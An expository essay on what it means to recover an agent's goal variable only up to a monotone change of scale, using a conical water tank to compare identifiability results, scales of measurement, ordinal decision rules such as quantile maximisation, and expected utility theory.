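# What a goal variable means when it is known only up to a monotone change of scale

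## What it means to recover a goal variable up to a monotone change of scale

A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a quantity that nobody measures directly but that helps produce the data people do measure. For example, a student's ability affects their exam answers, and a disease causes symptoms. Much work in statistics and machine learning is about when the data are enough to recover the hidden variable. Often the data determine it except for certain changes, which more data of the same kind can't rule out. Statisticians then say the variable is identified *up to* those changes.

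A hidden variable is a *goal variable* for an agent, such as an animal, a firm or a computer program, if the agent's choices tend to raise it or tend to lower it. Several methods for recovering hidden variables don't determine each variable's scale, and some also don't determine which end is high and which is low. Someone who recovers a goal variable this way can rank outcomes, though perhaps in reverse, but can't yet say how far apart they are. Whether that is enough to know the agent's goal depends on what a goal is, and there is more than one serious answer.

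### One model and what it leaves open

A water tank shaped like a cone, point down, can hold water to any depth z from 0 to 10 metres. A camera photographs the tank, and each photograph is a long list of pixel values x = f(z), where f is some function. A program has to recover z from many of these photographs, with no labels and no ruler in the picture.

Suppose one program turns each photograph into the depth, and a rival turns each photograph into the depth cubed. (In a cone the volume of water is proportional to the cube of the depth, so the rival is in effect reporting volume.) Write h for cubing and h⁻¹ for taking the cube root. Then

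x = f(z) = f(h⁻¹(h(z))).

If a photograph is produced by applying f to a hidden variable z, we can describe it equally well by taking the hidden variable to be h(z) = z³ and the function to be "take the cube root, then apply f". Both accounts produce the same photographs with the same frequencies, so we cannot use the photographs to choose between them. The same holds for any invertible h, because f is unknown and could be replaced by "undo h, then apply f".

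*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) gives this argument in general form, pointing out that identification fails trivially unless one restricts the functions f and the distributions of z. A change h remains possible only if the altered function and the altered distribution both satisfy the restrictions. An identification theorem therefore states a set of restrictions and describes the changes that remain possible under them.

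Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden causes, and the causal links among them, from raw data such as images. It often relies on datasets in which something has intervened on the hidden variables. The equivalence class most relevant here comes from von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, who assumed no parametric form for the causal mechanisms or f. They proved that two hidden variables can be recovered, though only up to this class, from ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each, provided the mechanisms are not fine-tuned to one another. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. For any number of variables, two distinct perfect interventions on each are enough.

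These data recover the variables up to a reordering that respects the causal graph and a separate diffeomorphism, a smooth function with a smooth inverse, applied to each variable. Solutions that differ only in these ways count as equivalent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also showed that interventions cannot shrink this class of solutions, because for any intervention on the true variables, an equally sparse intervention on the distorted ones produces the same observations. For example, filling the tank to a depth of 6 is the same act as filling it to a cubed depth of 216.

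A monotone change of scale preserves the causal graph. It also preserves the strength of each causal influence, if we measure that strength by a divergence between probability distributions that stays the same when both are relabelled in the same way. It does not preserve the exact outcome of an intervention, as von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge, because the scale used to state that outcome is arbitrary.

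Recent papers use nearly the same class. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a commonly used standard under which each learned variable equals an invertible function of one true variable. *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) studies systems whose mechanisms shift gradually, such as a car entering a bend, and proves that each recovered variable is a strictly monotonic function of a true one. Li and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, often more realistic, in which the variables are recovered in blocks and any invertible map may mix the variables within a block. A recovered coordinate might then combine the water's depth with its temperature, and even the ranking of tanks by depth would be lost.

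### Where stronger results get their scale

Some theorems narrow the possibilities further. If f must be linear, the variable cannot be replaced by its cube, because f would then have to take the cube root before applying a linear function, and the combination is not linear. The scale comes from an assumption about how the variable shows up in the data. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) uses a linear f and contrasts the class of smooth one-variable distortions with a stronger standard that allows only reordering, rescaling and changes of sign.

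Other assumptions can serve the same purpose. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses changes in the noise that drives a continuous-time process, and proves that each variable can be recovered up to a stretch, a shift and a possible reversal. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) recovers one group of hidden variables up to reordering, scaling and a shift, but a second group only up to a linear mixture of its members.

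The sign is harder to determine. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues sets it by convention. In their simulations, they match the estimate to the truth by choosing the best signed reordering, which works because the truth is known in a simulation.

Setting the hidden variable's mean to zero and variance to one by convention removes shifts and stretches of the scale, but not bends. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves a related theorem. When the shape of the hidden distribution is flexible, a change in that distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the model's parameters and leave the observed data exactly as they were. Fixing the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments does not prevent this. An external anchor does help. Fan and colleagues report that the mixing weights in their method may come out on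 a distorted scale, and that boundary conditions correct the distortion when they are available.

### Why a continuous invertible change keeps the ranking or reverses it

When a goal variable is recovered "up to an invertible function" and that function is continuous on an interval, the order of outcomes is either preserved or reversed. If h is continuous on an interval and never takes the same value twice, then h is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing throughout. The University of Edinburgh's analysis notes prove this under the heading *4.10 The continuous inverse function theorem*. The proof needs only the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function on an interval takes every value between any two of its values.

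If a < c < b and h(a) < h(b), then h(c) must lie strictly between h(a) and h(b). If h(c) were below h(a), the function would have to rise past h(a) between c and b, so it would take that value twice. If h(c) were above h(b), the function would have to pass through h(b) between a and c, so it would take that value twice. If h(c) equaled h(a) or h(b), the function would also repeat a value.

For any two points c < d strictly between a and b, the previous step gives h(c) < h(b). The same reasoning applied to c < d < b gives h(c) < h(d), so h increases on the whole stretch from a to b. If h(a) > h(b) instead, the same argument applied to −h shows that h decreases on that stretch. The function h cannot increase on one stretch of the interval and decrease on another, because a single longer stretch contains both, and h has only one direction there.

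For the tank, knowing depth "up to a continuous invertible function" means knowing the ranking of outcomes by depth, except that the order may be reversed. Either way, an outcome that lies between two others stays between them.

The interval condition matters as much as continuity. In *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, Morioka and Hyvärinen (2024) recover each variable up to an invertible transformation, and they explicitly assume that its possible values form a connected set, which on a line is an interval. In the theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues, densities that are positive everywhere guarantee the same condition.

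### When the variable comes in separate levels

Suppose the depth is always either between 0 and 1 metre or between 2 and 3 metres. Let h add 2 to the low depths and subtract 2 from the high ones. This h is invertible and continuous on the two intervals. It places every low tank above every high one but keeps the order within each group, so the resulting ranking is neither the true one nor its reverse.

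The problem is worse when the goal variable has separate levels, because every one-to-one relabelling is invertible and continuity rules none of them out. Three levels have six relabellings, of which one keeps the ranking and one reverses it. Ten levels have 3,628,800, and still only two keep or reverse the ranking.

Theorems about discrete variables recover them only up to a relabelling of their values, unless further assumptions or data are added. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024) recovers a discrete variable up to an invertible function, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) recovers a hidden variable up to a bijection that permutes its values. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) infers hidden actions from demonstrations. If the space of observations is connected,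 the same relabelling holds everywhere in it, but the labels still have no order. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) treats label swapping as generally harmless in practice. That is reasonable when the task is to tell groups apart, but not when the variable is a goal, because swapping "full" and "empty" turns an agent that fills tanks into one that drains them.

Zhang and colleagues see discreteness as an advantage because a discrete hidden variable has a smaller, more manageable set of alternatives than a continuous one. They argue that a continuous variable can be distorted in so many ways that its numerical values carry no stable meaning. The advantage is less clear for anyone who wants to read off a ranking, because distortions of a discrete variable can change the order of its values, while those of a continuous variable preserve it.

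The basic model in Zhang and colleagues' theorem has binary hidden variables, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. Without a further condition, one could swap "mastered" and "not mastered" for any skill. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the model's predictor for an exam item is higher for every student who has all the skills the item requires than for any student who lacks at least one. This rules out the swaps, and a similar condition for variables with several ordered levels rules out reordering the levels. In both cases, the direction comes from a substantive belief about how the variable affects something observable.

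### Scales of measurement

Measurement theory has names for these degrees of ignorance. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. They differ in which changes turn one legitimate assignment of numbers into another. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any one-to-one change. Narens (1981) defines the other three types exactly. An ordinal scale allows every strictly increasing change. An interval scale allows multiplication by a positive number and the addition of any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive number.

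*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) attributes to Stevens the rule that goes with this classification, which is to use only statistics that do not vary between legitimate representations. An increasing change of scale never alters which outcome is at the median, but it can alter which outcome is at the mean unless it is a change that an interval scale allows. This matters for goals because an expected value is a mean.

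| Changes that remain possible | Type of scale | Ranking | Direction | Zero point | Ratios of differences | Expected-value comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | Absolute | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Scaling: az, with a > 0 | Ratio | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Positive affine: az + b, with a > 0 | Interval | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Any strictly increasing change | Ordinal | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
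| Any strictly monotone change, in either direction | Ordinal, direction unknown | Kept up to reversal | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Any one-to-one relabelling | Nominal | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Scaling loses the unit, which has no column in the table. The result about continuous-time processes falls between two rows because it allows affine changes with a negative factor as well as a positive one. These changes preserve ratios of differences, since the factor cancels even when it is negative. But the direction is lost, so every expected-value comparison might be reversed.

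### A choice that turns on the scale

Suppose the agent operates the pump, and consider three outcomes with depths 0, 6 and 10. The recovered variable may be z, z³ or −z³. In the cone, z³ represents the volume of water, and −z³ represents the empty space above it, apart from a constant. Because the tank can stand at any depth in between, the argument about intervals applies. Both z and z³ rank 10 highest, then 6, then 0, while −z³ reverses that order. If 0, 6 and 10 were the only possible depths, there could be four other relabellings, each ranking the depths in an order that is neither this one nor its reverse.

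The operator has two options. One leaves the water at a depth of 6 for certain. The other is a lottery, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. It gives a 55% chance of a depth of 10 and a 45% chance of 0.

- In terms of z, the lottery has an expected value of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, against 6 for the sure thing. The sure thing wins.
- In terms of z³, the lottery has an expected value of 0.55 × 1000 = 550, against 216. The lottery wins.
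- In terms of −z³, the figures are −550 and −216. The sure thing wins.

An operator who maximises expected depth and one who maximises expected volume rank certain outcomes the same way but choose differently when offered this lottery. An operator who maximises the expected value of −z³ likes an empty tank best, yet makes the same choice here as the one who maximises expected depth. So we can't tell from this choice alone whether an operator wants more water or less.

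Cubing is a severe distortion, but a slight bend would do. With z raised to the power k, the lottery wins as soon as k exceeds about 1.17. Nor is there anything special about 55%. An increasing h may put h(6) anywhere between h(0) and h(10), so for any probability strictly between 0 and 1 some increasing scale favours the lottery and another favours the sure thing. The differences behind this are easy to see. Going from 6 to 10 is two thirds as large a step as going from 0 to 6 if one counts depth, and about 3.6 times as large if one counts volume. (One technicality: z³ is flat at zero, so its inverse is not smooth there, and the class of von Kügelgen and colleagues strictly excludes it. The function z³ + z has no flat point and gives 555.5 against 222, with the same winner.)

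Under the standard axioms for choice among lotteries, an agent's preferences determine a scale up to a positive affine change. The photographs contain no such preferences, and a method that uses only photographs has no substitute for them.

### From a variable to a goal

Depth is recoverable from the photographs whether or not anyone is running the pump, because the identification theorems above concern how data arise from hidden variables and do not require a variable to be anyone's goal. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) brings 30 existing identification results under one framework, in which methods find variables by what stays the same across parts of the data, such as a feature that two views of a scene share. It shows that these invariances need not be causal. The theorems also leave the order of the variables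 open, so a method that returns depth, temperature and brightness does not indicate which one the operator cares about.

Calling depth a goal variable therefore adds the claim that the operator's choices tend to raise or lower it across a range of circumstances. The evidence for that has to come from behaviour or from the mechanism that produces it, and within that mechanism a change in the variable's scale can be offset by a change in the part that uses it. If an operator runs the pump harder whenever the tank leaks, there is good reason to think the water level matters to them, but they could care about either depth or volume.

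## The view that a ranking is already a complete goal

Ordinalism, an old view in economics, holds that the pump operator's goal is a ranking of the tanks, and that the numbers only label positions in that ranking. Depth and volume put every pair of tanks in the same order, so on this view there is no further question of which one the operator cares about.

### The case from choices without risk

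Earlier economists, such as Alfred Marshall and Francis Edgeworth, thought of utility as a quantity that anyone could measure given enough facts. Vilfredo Pareto started instead from the trades a person would accept. Someone with a kilo of bread and a kilo of wine might be just as content with 0.9 kilos of bread and 1.2 of wine. Pareto gave such combinations the same number and any preferred combination a higher one, but the numbers were otherwise arbitrary.

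Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, argued that Pareto had proved a result, not merely changed the method. A utility function determines a single ranking, which many other functions also produce. One can number successive positions in the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or even 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. They wrote that, judging by behaviour alone, "any such series would do absolutely as well as any other".

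The tank example supports this, since depth and volume lead to the same choice whenever the depth each option would produce is known for certain. They also give the same trade-offs. Suppose z depends on x hours of work by one pump and y hours by another. The extra y needed to make up for losing a small unit of x is the ratio of the two slopes, (∂z/∂x)/(∂z/∂y). If we replace z by h(z), the chain rule multiplies both slopes by h′(z), which cancels wherever it is not zero. Hicks and Allen called this ratio the marginal rate of substitution and rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on it.

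Ordinalists also had to give some things up, including the older claim that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Whether this "diminishing marginal utility" holds depends on the choice of scale. In a conical tank that widens upward, for example, each further litre adds less depth than the last but the same volume. An ordinalist therefore has to treat diminishing marginal utility as a remark about the numerical labels. Hicks and Allen replaced it with a claim about trade-offs: the more of one good a person has already accepted in exchange for another, the more of it they need to make up for losing the next unit of the other.

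Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, break ordinalism into separate claims, among them that a utility function merely represents preferences, that preferences merely order the options, and that choices reveal only that order. Utility is ordinal only if one accepts both of the first two claims. The second is the most open to attack, and Pareto wavered on it. He allowed that a consumer might know whether one change satisfied them more than another, but set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. Current textbooks are firmer. Baccelli and Mongin quote Hal Varian's, in which he writes that describing choice behaviour does not require cardinal utility.

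The ranking must cover the things the agent chooses between. Suppose the operator must choose between two plans for the next two days, one giving depths of 0 and then 10, the other a depth of 6 on both days. Neither plan involves risk, but a ranking of single depths still does not settle the choice. Adding up the depths favours the steady plan by 12 to 10, while adding up their cubes favours the other by 1000 to 432. An ordinalist could consistently ask for a ranking of whole two-day plans, but a method that recovers only z cannot supply one.

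### What every increasing scale agrees on

Hicks and Allen hoped that the same logic of choice would carry over to risk. Part of it does, through first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery A dominates lottery B if, for every level t, A is at least as likely as B to give an outcome of t or better (P(A ≥ t) ≥ P(B ≥ t)), and for some t it is more likely. This definition uses only the order of outcomes.

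If A dominates B, then A has at least as high an expected utility on every increasing scale. One spin of a wheel with positions from 0 to 1 can settle both lotteries. A's outcomes sit around the wheel from worst to best, each covering a stretch as long as its probability, and B's sit on an inner ring in the same way. Dominance guarantees that A's outcome is at least as good as B's at every position, because if B's were better at some position, B would be more likely than A to yield an outcome at least that good. On any increasing scale, A's utility is therefore at least as high as B's at every position, and so is its expected utility, which is the average over all positions.

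The converse also holds. If A does not dominate B, and the two differ, then there is some level that B is more likely than A to reach. A utility function that rises steeply at that level and is almost flat elsewhere gives B the higher expected utility. So A dominates B exactly when A has the higher expected utility on every increasing scale.

The operator's earlier lottery gives a 55% chance of a depth of 10 metres and a 45% chance of 0. If the worse outcome improves from 0 to 2, the new lottery dominates the old one, with a higher expected depth (6.4 against 5.5) and a higher expected volume (553.6 against 550, in units of cubed depth). But dominance does not settle the choice between the original lottery and a certain depth of 6, because the certain option is more likely to reach 5 metres (100% against 55%) and the lottery is more likely to reach 8 (55% against 0%). Dominance also fails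 to settle the choice whenever a certain outcome lies strictly between a lottery's best and worst outcomes, which covers most of the gambles anyone would hesitate over.

### Rules that need only a ranking

An ordinalist who wants an answer in these cases needs a rule for choosing between lotteries that does not use distances. The best-known is maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The lottery's worst outcome is an empty tank, so the operator takes the certain 6. The opposite rule, maximax, selects the option whose best possible outcome is best, which here is the lottery. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, repeats the common complaint that both rules depend on outcomes that may be extreme and unlikely, and remarks that people who followed maximin would neither invest nor drive.

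A family of rules lies between maximin and maximax. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, proposed an agent who maximises a fixed quantile of utility. For a number α between 0 and 1, the α-quantile of a lottery is the smallest level t such that the chance of getting t or less is at least α. On the wheel, it is the outcome at position α. The median is the quantile with α = 0.5. Rostek treats maximin and maximax as the ends of the family, with α equal to 0 and 1 respectively.

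An increasing change of scale h changes the values of the outcomes on the wheel but not their order or probabilities. The α-quantile of h(z) is therefore h applied to the α-quantile of z, and h cannot change which of two quantiles is larger. Under the median rule, the operator values the lottery at its median depth, which is 10 because the chance of an empty tank is only 45%. The operator compares 10 with 6 and gambles. On the scale z³, the operator compares 1000 with 216 and gambles again. Maximising an expected value, by contrast, gave opposite answers on these two scales.

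Manski also discusses a rule, dating back at least to Harald Cramér in 1930, of choosing the option most likely to exceed some critical outcome. An operator who needs more than 5 metres takes the certain 6, and one who needs more than 8 takes the lottery. Relabelling the depths doesn't change the choice as long as the critical depth is relabelled too. Kenneth Arrow noted that the rule is the same as maximising expected utility with a utility of 1 above the critical level and 0 at or below it.

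Two results limit an ordinalist's choice among such rules. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, showed that quantiles are the only measures of a lottery that move with every change of scale, respect dominance and meet a continuity condition. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, used fewer assumptions. They consider an agent who can compare any two lotteries consistently, looks only at the probabilities of outcomes, and regards each lottery as exactly as good as some certain outcome. If no continuous increasing change to the outcomes changes this agent's comparisons, then the agent either maximises a quantile, minimises one, or is indifferent between all lotteries. Under those assumptions, an ordinalist who wants a full theory of risky choice only has to choose a quantile and whether to maximise or minimise it.

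### What these rules ignore

Manski points out that an agent who maximises a quantile ignores the shape of the distribution on either side of it. An operator who maximises the median would therefore give up a guaranteed depth of 6 for a 51% chance of 6.1 and a 49% chance of an empty tank, which most people would call reckless.

An ordinalist can reasonably reply that the gamble looks reckless because 6.1 seems barely better than 6 and an empty tank seems far worse, and those are claims about distances. On a scale that puts 6.1 far enough above 6, even someone maximising an expected value would accept the gamble. The objection depends on the disputed assumption that the gaps between outcomes have sizes that matter to the operator. But the reply works only for an agent who is indifferent to those gaps. Rostek advises against quantile rules in problems where the spread of outcomes matters.

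Another objection uses only the ranking. One lottery gives a 55% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 0, and a second gives a 55% chance of 10 and a 45% chance of 5. The second dominates the first, but both have a median of 10, so the operator is indifferent. Manski accepts that this is a defect and proposes breaking ties with further quantiles. If the operator looks next at the 0.25-quantile, which is 0 for the first lottery and 5 for the second, the operator chooses the second. This repair is also purely ordinal, but it doesn't help with the 51% gamble, because the medians there differ and there is no tie to break.

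An operator who uses the median rule can also reverse a plan when risks come in stages. Manski observes that quantiles do not combine neatly across compound lotteries, which are lotteries whose prizes are lotteries. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the pump fails and the tank ends up empty. If the pump works, the operator may choose between the certain 6 and the original lottery. Before knowing whether it works, the operator compares two plans. Planning to take the certain option gives a 60% chance of 6 and a 40% chance of 0, with a median of 6. Planning to gamble gives a 33% chance of 10 and a 67% chance of 0, with a median of 0. The operator therefore plans to take the certain option, but once the pump works, the lottery has a median of 10 and the operator switches to it. An operator who maximises the expected value of either z or z³ never reverses a plan in this way, because the chance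 of failure affects both plans equally.

Ignoring distances also has advantages. A quantile exists even when outcomes are so spread out that the mean does not, and it makes sense for outcomes such as careers or letter grades, which have an order but no agreed distances. Rostek also considers a planner who asks citizens how dense a road network they want. Almost everyone has a reason to exaggerate if the planner builds to the average answer, but nobody gains by misreporting if the planner builds to the median. *Do people maximize quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) reports that quantiles already guide decisions in investment analysis and in the mining, oil and gas industries.

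### Which quantile?

The ordinalist still has to explain α. The ranking of depths is the same for every quantile rule, but the operator takes the certain 6 if α is 0.45 or less and gambles if α is higher. If two operators can share a ranking and still choose differently, the ranking does not seem to be the complete goal.

The ordinalist can answer that α measures caution, and that caution is not part of the agent's goal. Both operators want fuller tanks, but one takes more risks to get them. Manski's theory supports this division, because in it an agent with a higher α is more willing to take risks, whatever each agent wants. One can therefore compare the caution of agents who rank outcomes quite differently. In expected utility theory, the curve of a single function has to express both the agent's goal and its caution.

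The value of α is also not arbitrary, since Rostek proves that when it is strictly between 0 and 1, an agent's choices determine both α and the agent's beliefs about how likely events are. One could find the operator's α by offering a choice between a certain depth of 6 and a gamble between a depth of 10 and an empty tank, then lowering the chance of the empty tank until the operator takes the gamble. This happens once that chance falls below α. Under the median rule, the switching point is 50%, even if the certain depth is 3 or 9. For an operator who maximises expected depth, the switching point changes with the certain depth.

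This answer depends on the assumption that the agent follows a quantile rule. If the switching point moves, no single α describes the operator, and the distances between outcomes are affecting the choices. Manski did not claim that ordinal rules are better than expected utility, either as advice or as a description of behaviour. He thought each showed one way of choosing rationally. Ordinalism is therefore well supported for choices among outcomes that are certain. Under risk it holds for some possible agents, and a particular agent's behaviour determines whether it is one of them.

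Some practical procedures need only a ranking. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers from a language model, for instance, uses only the order of the scores.

### When the direction is unknown

All of this assumes we know which end of the ranking is better. Here is what each rule recommends when the operator chooses between the guaranteed depth of 6 and the original lottery.

| Rule | Scale z | Scale z³ | Scale −z³ |
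|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Certain 6 | Lottery | Certain 6 |
| Maximin | Certain 6 | Certain 6 | Certain 6 |
| Median | Lottery | Lottery | Certain 6 |
| Maximax | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery |

Under the three ordinal rules, z and z³ always lead to the same choice. Reversing the scale may or may not change it. An operator following maximin, a very cautious rule, takes the certain 6 whether they want more water or less, because the lottery could leave the tank full or empty, and one of those is the worst outcome either way. Their choice here therefore doesn't show which direction they prefer.

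Unlike other quantiles, the median stays in the middle of the order when the scale is reversed. Fadina and colleagues show that reversal turns the α-quantile into the (1 − α)-quantile, so a cautious rule for someone who wants more water corresponds to a bold one for someone who wants less. They prove that if both increasing and decreasing changes of scale are allowed, only the median of the rescaled values always equals the rescaled median, at least for distributions with no gaps in their range. Their theorem about agents also covers an agent who minimises a quantile, so it does not settle whether higher or lower values are better.

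When outcomes are certain, reversing the scale reverses every choice between two different depths in the tank. If a method recovers the variable but not its direction, an ordinalist is left with two complete goals, filling the tank and draining it, and needs separate evidence to tell which one the operator has.

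## The view that expected utility fixes the scale of a goal

The pump operator has to rank lotteries over depths as well as the depths themselves, and a ranking of lotteries contains far more information than a ranking of depths. If the ranking of lotteries meets a few conditions, it fixes the utility scale except for the choice of a zero and a unit. On this view, which is standard in economics, an operator who maximises expected depth and one who maximises expected volume have different goals, even though they rank all tanks in the same order.

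The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent than how it orders outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in their 1944 book on game theory. Levin remarks in *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006) that they regarded it as something of a side note.

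### The axioms and the theorem

The modern version rests on four conditions, or axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the operator prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the operator prefers A to B and B to C, the operator prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the operator prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the operator prefers A to B, the operator also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, provided both options lead to the same thing, C, the rest of the time.

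Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. In Levin's example, the three outcomes are gaining $10, gaining nothing and being killed. Continuity requires that some chance of death be small enough to accept for $10. Someone who crosses a road to collect $10 accepts such a chance.

This view depends mostly on the independence axiom, which has no counterpart in ordinary consumer theory. Levin points out that someone who prefers two Cokes to two Twinkies need not prefer two Cokes and a Twinkie to one Coke and two Twinkies, because goods consumed together can affect each other's value. In a lottery only one of the outcomes happens, so C cannot interact with A or B. The median rule violates this axiom. The operator who followed it preferred the gamble to a guaranteed depth of 6, but reversed that preference once both options carried the same 40% risk of pump failure.

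Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state independence explicitly. According to Mongin's *Expected Utility Theory* (1997), Jacob Marschak, and Israel Herstein with John Milnor, derived the expected utility formula from explicit axioms in the early 1950s. The result is still called the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when one can give each outcome x a utility u(x) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

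The proof in Levin's notes constructs the utilities. With finitely many outcomes, one is best and one is worst. Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, is always better. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. This chance is unique, because any higher chance would be strictly better, and it is defined as the utility u(x). In any lottery, each outcome x can then be replaced by a chance u(x) of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. By independence, the operator is indifferent to the replacement. The result is a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). This chance is the expected utility of the original lottery, and the operator prefers whichever lottery makes it larger.

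### Why only a change of unit and zero remains

Let U(L) and V(L) be the expected utilities of a lottery L under two utility functions that both fit the operator's choices. The two functions rank all lotteries the same way, so V(L) = g(U(L)) for some strictly increasing function g.

Take two lotteries whose expected utilities under U are s and t, and mix them, so that the operator gets the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. Expected values average across a mixture. The mixture therefore has the value λs + (1 − λ)t under U and λg(s) + (1 − λ)g(t) under V. But its value under V is also g applied to its value under U, so

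g(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λg(s) + (1 − λ)g(t).

In other words, g preserves averages. If we choose the units of U so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, and put s = 1 and t = 0, we get

g(λ) = g(0) + λ(g(1) − g(0)).

This is a straight line that slopes upward because g is increasing. So V = aU + b with a greater than zero, which is a positive affine transformation. Denti, in *Expected Utility* (2015), reaches the same conclusion without assuming a best or worst lottery, by taking two reference lotteries and treating the lotteries between, above and below them as separate cases.

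Cubing does not preserve averages. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an expected depth of 5, whose cube is 125, while the average of the cubes is 500. The operator's choices therefore rule out cubing, along with every other change that alters the ratios of differences.

### Measuring the scale with a standard gamble

We can measure the operator's utility for a depth of 6 with what decision theorists call a standard gamble. We assign utility 1 to a depth of 10 and utility 0 to an empty tank. We then offer the operator either a depth of 6 for certain or a lottery that gives a depth of 10 with probability p and an empty tank otherwise, and adjust p until the operator is indifferent. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of 6 is the value of p at indifference. That value is 6/10 = 0.6 if the operator's utility is proportional to z, and 216/1000 = 0.216 if it is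 proportional to z³. The two operators disagreed about the earlier lottery because its 55% chance of 10 lies between these values.

The method also works for outcomes beyond the two reference points. If we had given an empty tank utility 0 and a depth of 6 utility 1, a depth of 10 would have utility 1/p, which is about 1.67 if the goal is depth and 4.63 if it is volume.

Several standard gambles together can refute expected utility theory, but one cannot, because any single answer fits some utility scale. Suppose the operator is indifferent between a certain depth of 3 and a 30% chance of a depth of 10, with an empty tank otherwise. Suppose also that a certain depth of 6 is worth a 60% chance of the same gamble. Then the operator must be indifferent between a certain 3 and an even chance of 6 or an empty tank. If not, no utility scale fits all three answers. The method fails for an operator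 who follows the median rule, because the switching point is then always 50%. Depths of 3 and 6 would both get a utility of 0.5, although the operator prefers 6.

Preferences among lotteries also determine the goal's direction, since a certain outcome is a lottery with one prize. An operator with utility −z, who wants as little water as possible, is likewise indifferent at p = 0.6. But this operator rejects the lottery when p is above 0.6, and chooses an empty tank over a full one.

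Each of the operator's answers is a choice between two options, of the kind Hicks and Allen accepted, so the operator never has to report how much better one depth is than another. These ordinal choices yield a cardinal scale because the options include lotteries. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the theory only requires that the agent's choices determine one number for milk once we set tea at 1 and coffee at 0. It doesn't require anything to make tea's utility 3 rather than 100, or twice that of coffee.

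An ordinalist can accept the theorem and still insist that the operator has only a ranking, now of lotteries. This is partly right, because the cube of a lottery's expected depth ranks lotteries exactly as expected depth does, so choices alone don't determine which figure to use. The cubed figure, however, is not the expected value of any utility assigned to depths. Writing the goal as an expected value is a choice of notation, but the operator's indifference at 0.6 and not at 0.216 is a fact about the operator, and neither the photographs nor a ranking of depths contains it.

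### How a change of scale changes attitudes to risk

An operator who prefers a certain depth to any lottery with the same average depth is risk-averse, and the utility function of such an operator is concave, meaning that it flattens as depth increases. The usual measure of how strongly it bends, for an increasing u, is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient,

A(z) = −u″(z)/u′(z),

where u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The second derivative alone would not do, because doubling all the utilities doubles it without changing any choice. Dividing by the slope cancels the unit.

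Now replace u by v = h(u), with h increasing. Crawford, in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (1991), derives the new coefficient from the chain rule:

A_v(z) = A_u(z) − [h″(u(z))/h′(u(z))] × u′(z).

The fraction h″/h′ measures how sharply h bends per unit of utility, and multiplying by u′ converts this to a bend per metre of depth. If h is affine, h″ is zero and the operator's attitude to risk stays the same. A concave h has a negative h″ and makes the operator more cautious, while a convex h makes the operator bolder. For example, cubing is convex, and applying it to u = z, for which A is zero everywhere, gives A(z) = −2/z, or minus one third per metre at a depth of 6 metres.

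John Pratt's 1964 paper, reprinted as *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013), relates the coefficient to the premium a person would pay to avoid a risk. For a small risk, the premium is roughly half the coefficient times the variance. An even chance of 5 or 7 metres has a variance of 1, so the operator with utility z³ should have a premium of about minus one sixth of a metre. The exact premium is close to this, since the gamble averages 6 metres and the operator values it the same as a certain 6.16 metres. For larger risks, Levin lists Pratt's equivalences. One utility function has a coefficient at least as high as another's at every depth if and only if it is a concave transformation of the other, and if and only if it values each lottery at the same certain depth or a lower one. Our original lottery is worth a certain 5.5 metres on the scale z and 8.19 metres on the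 scale z³.

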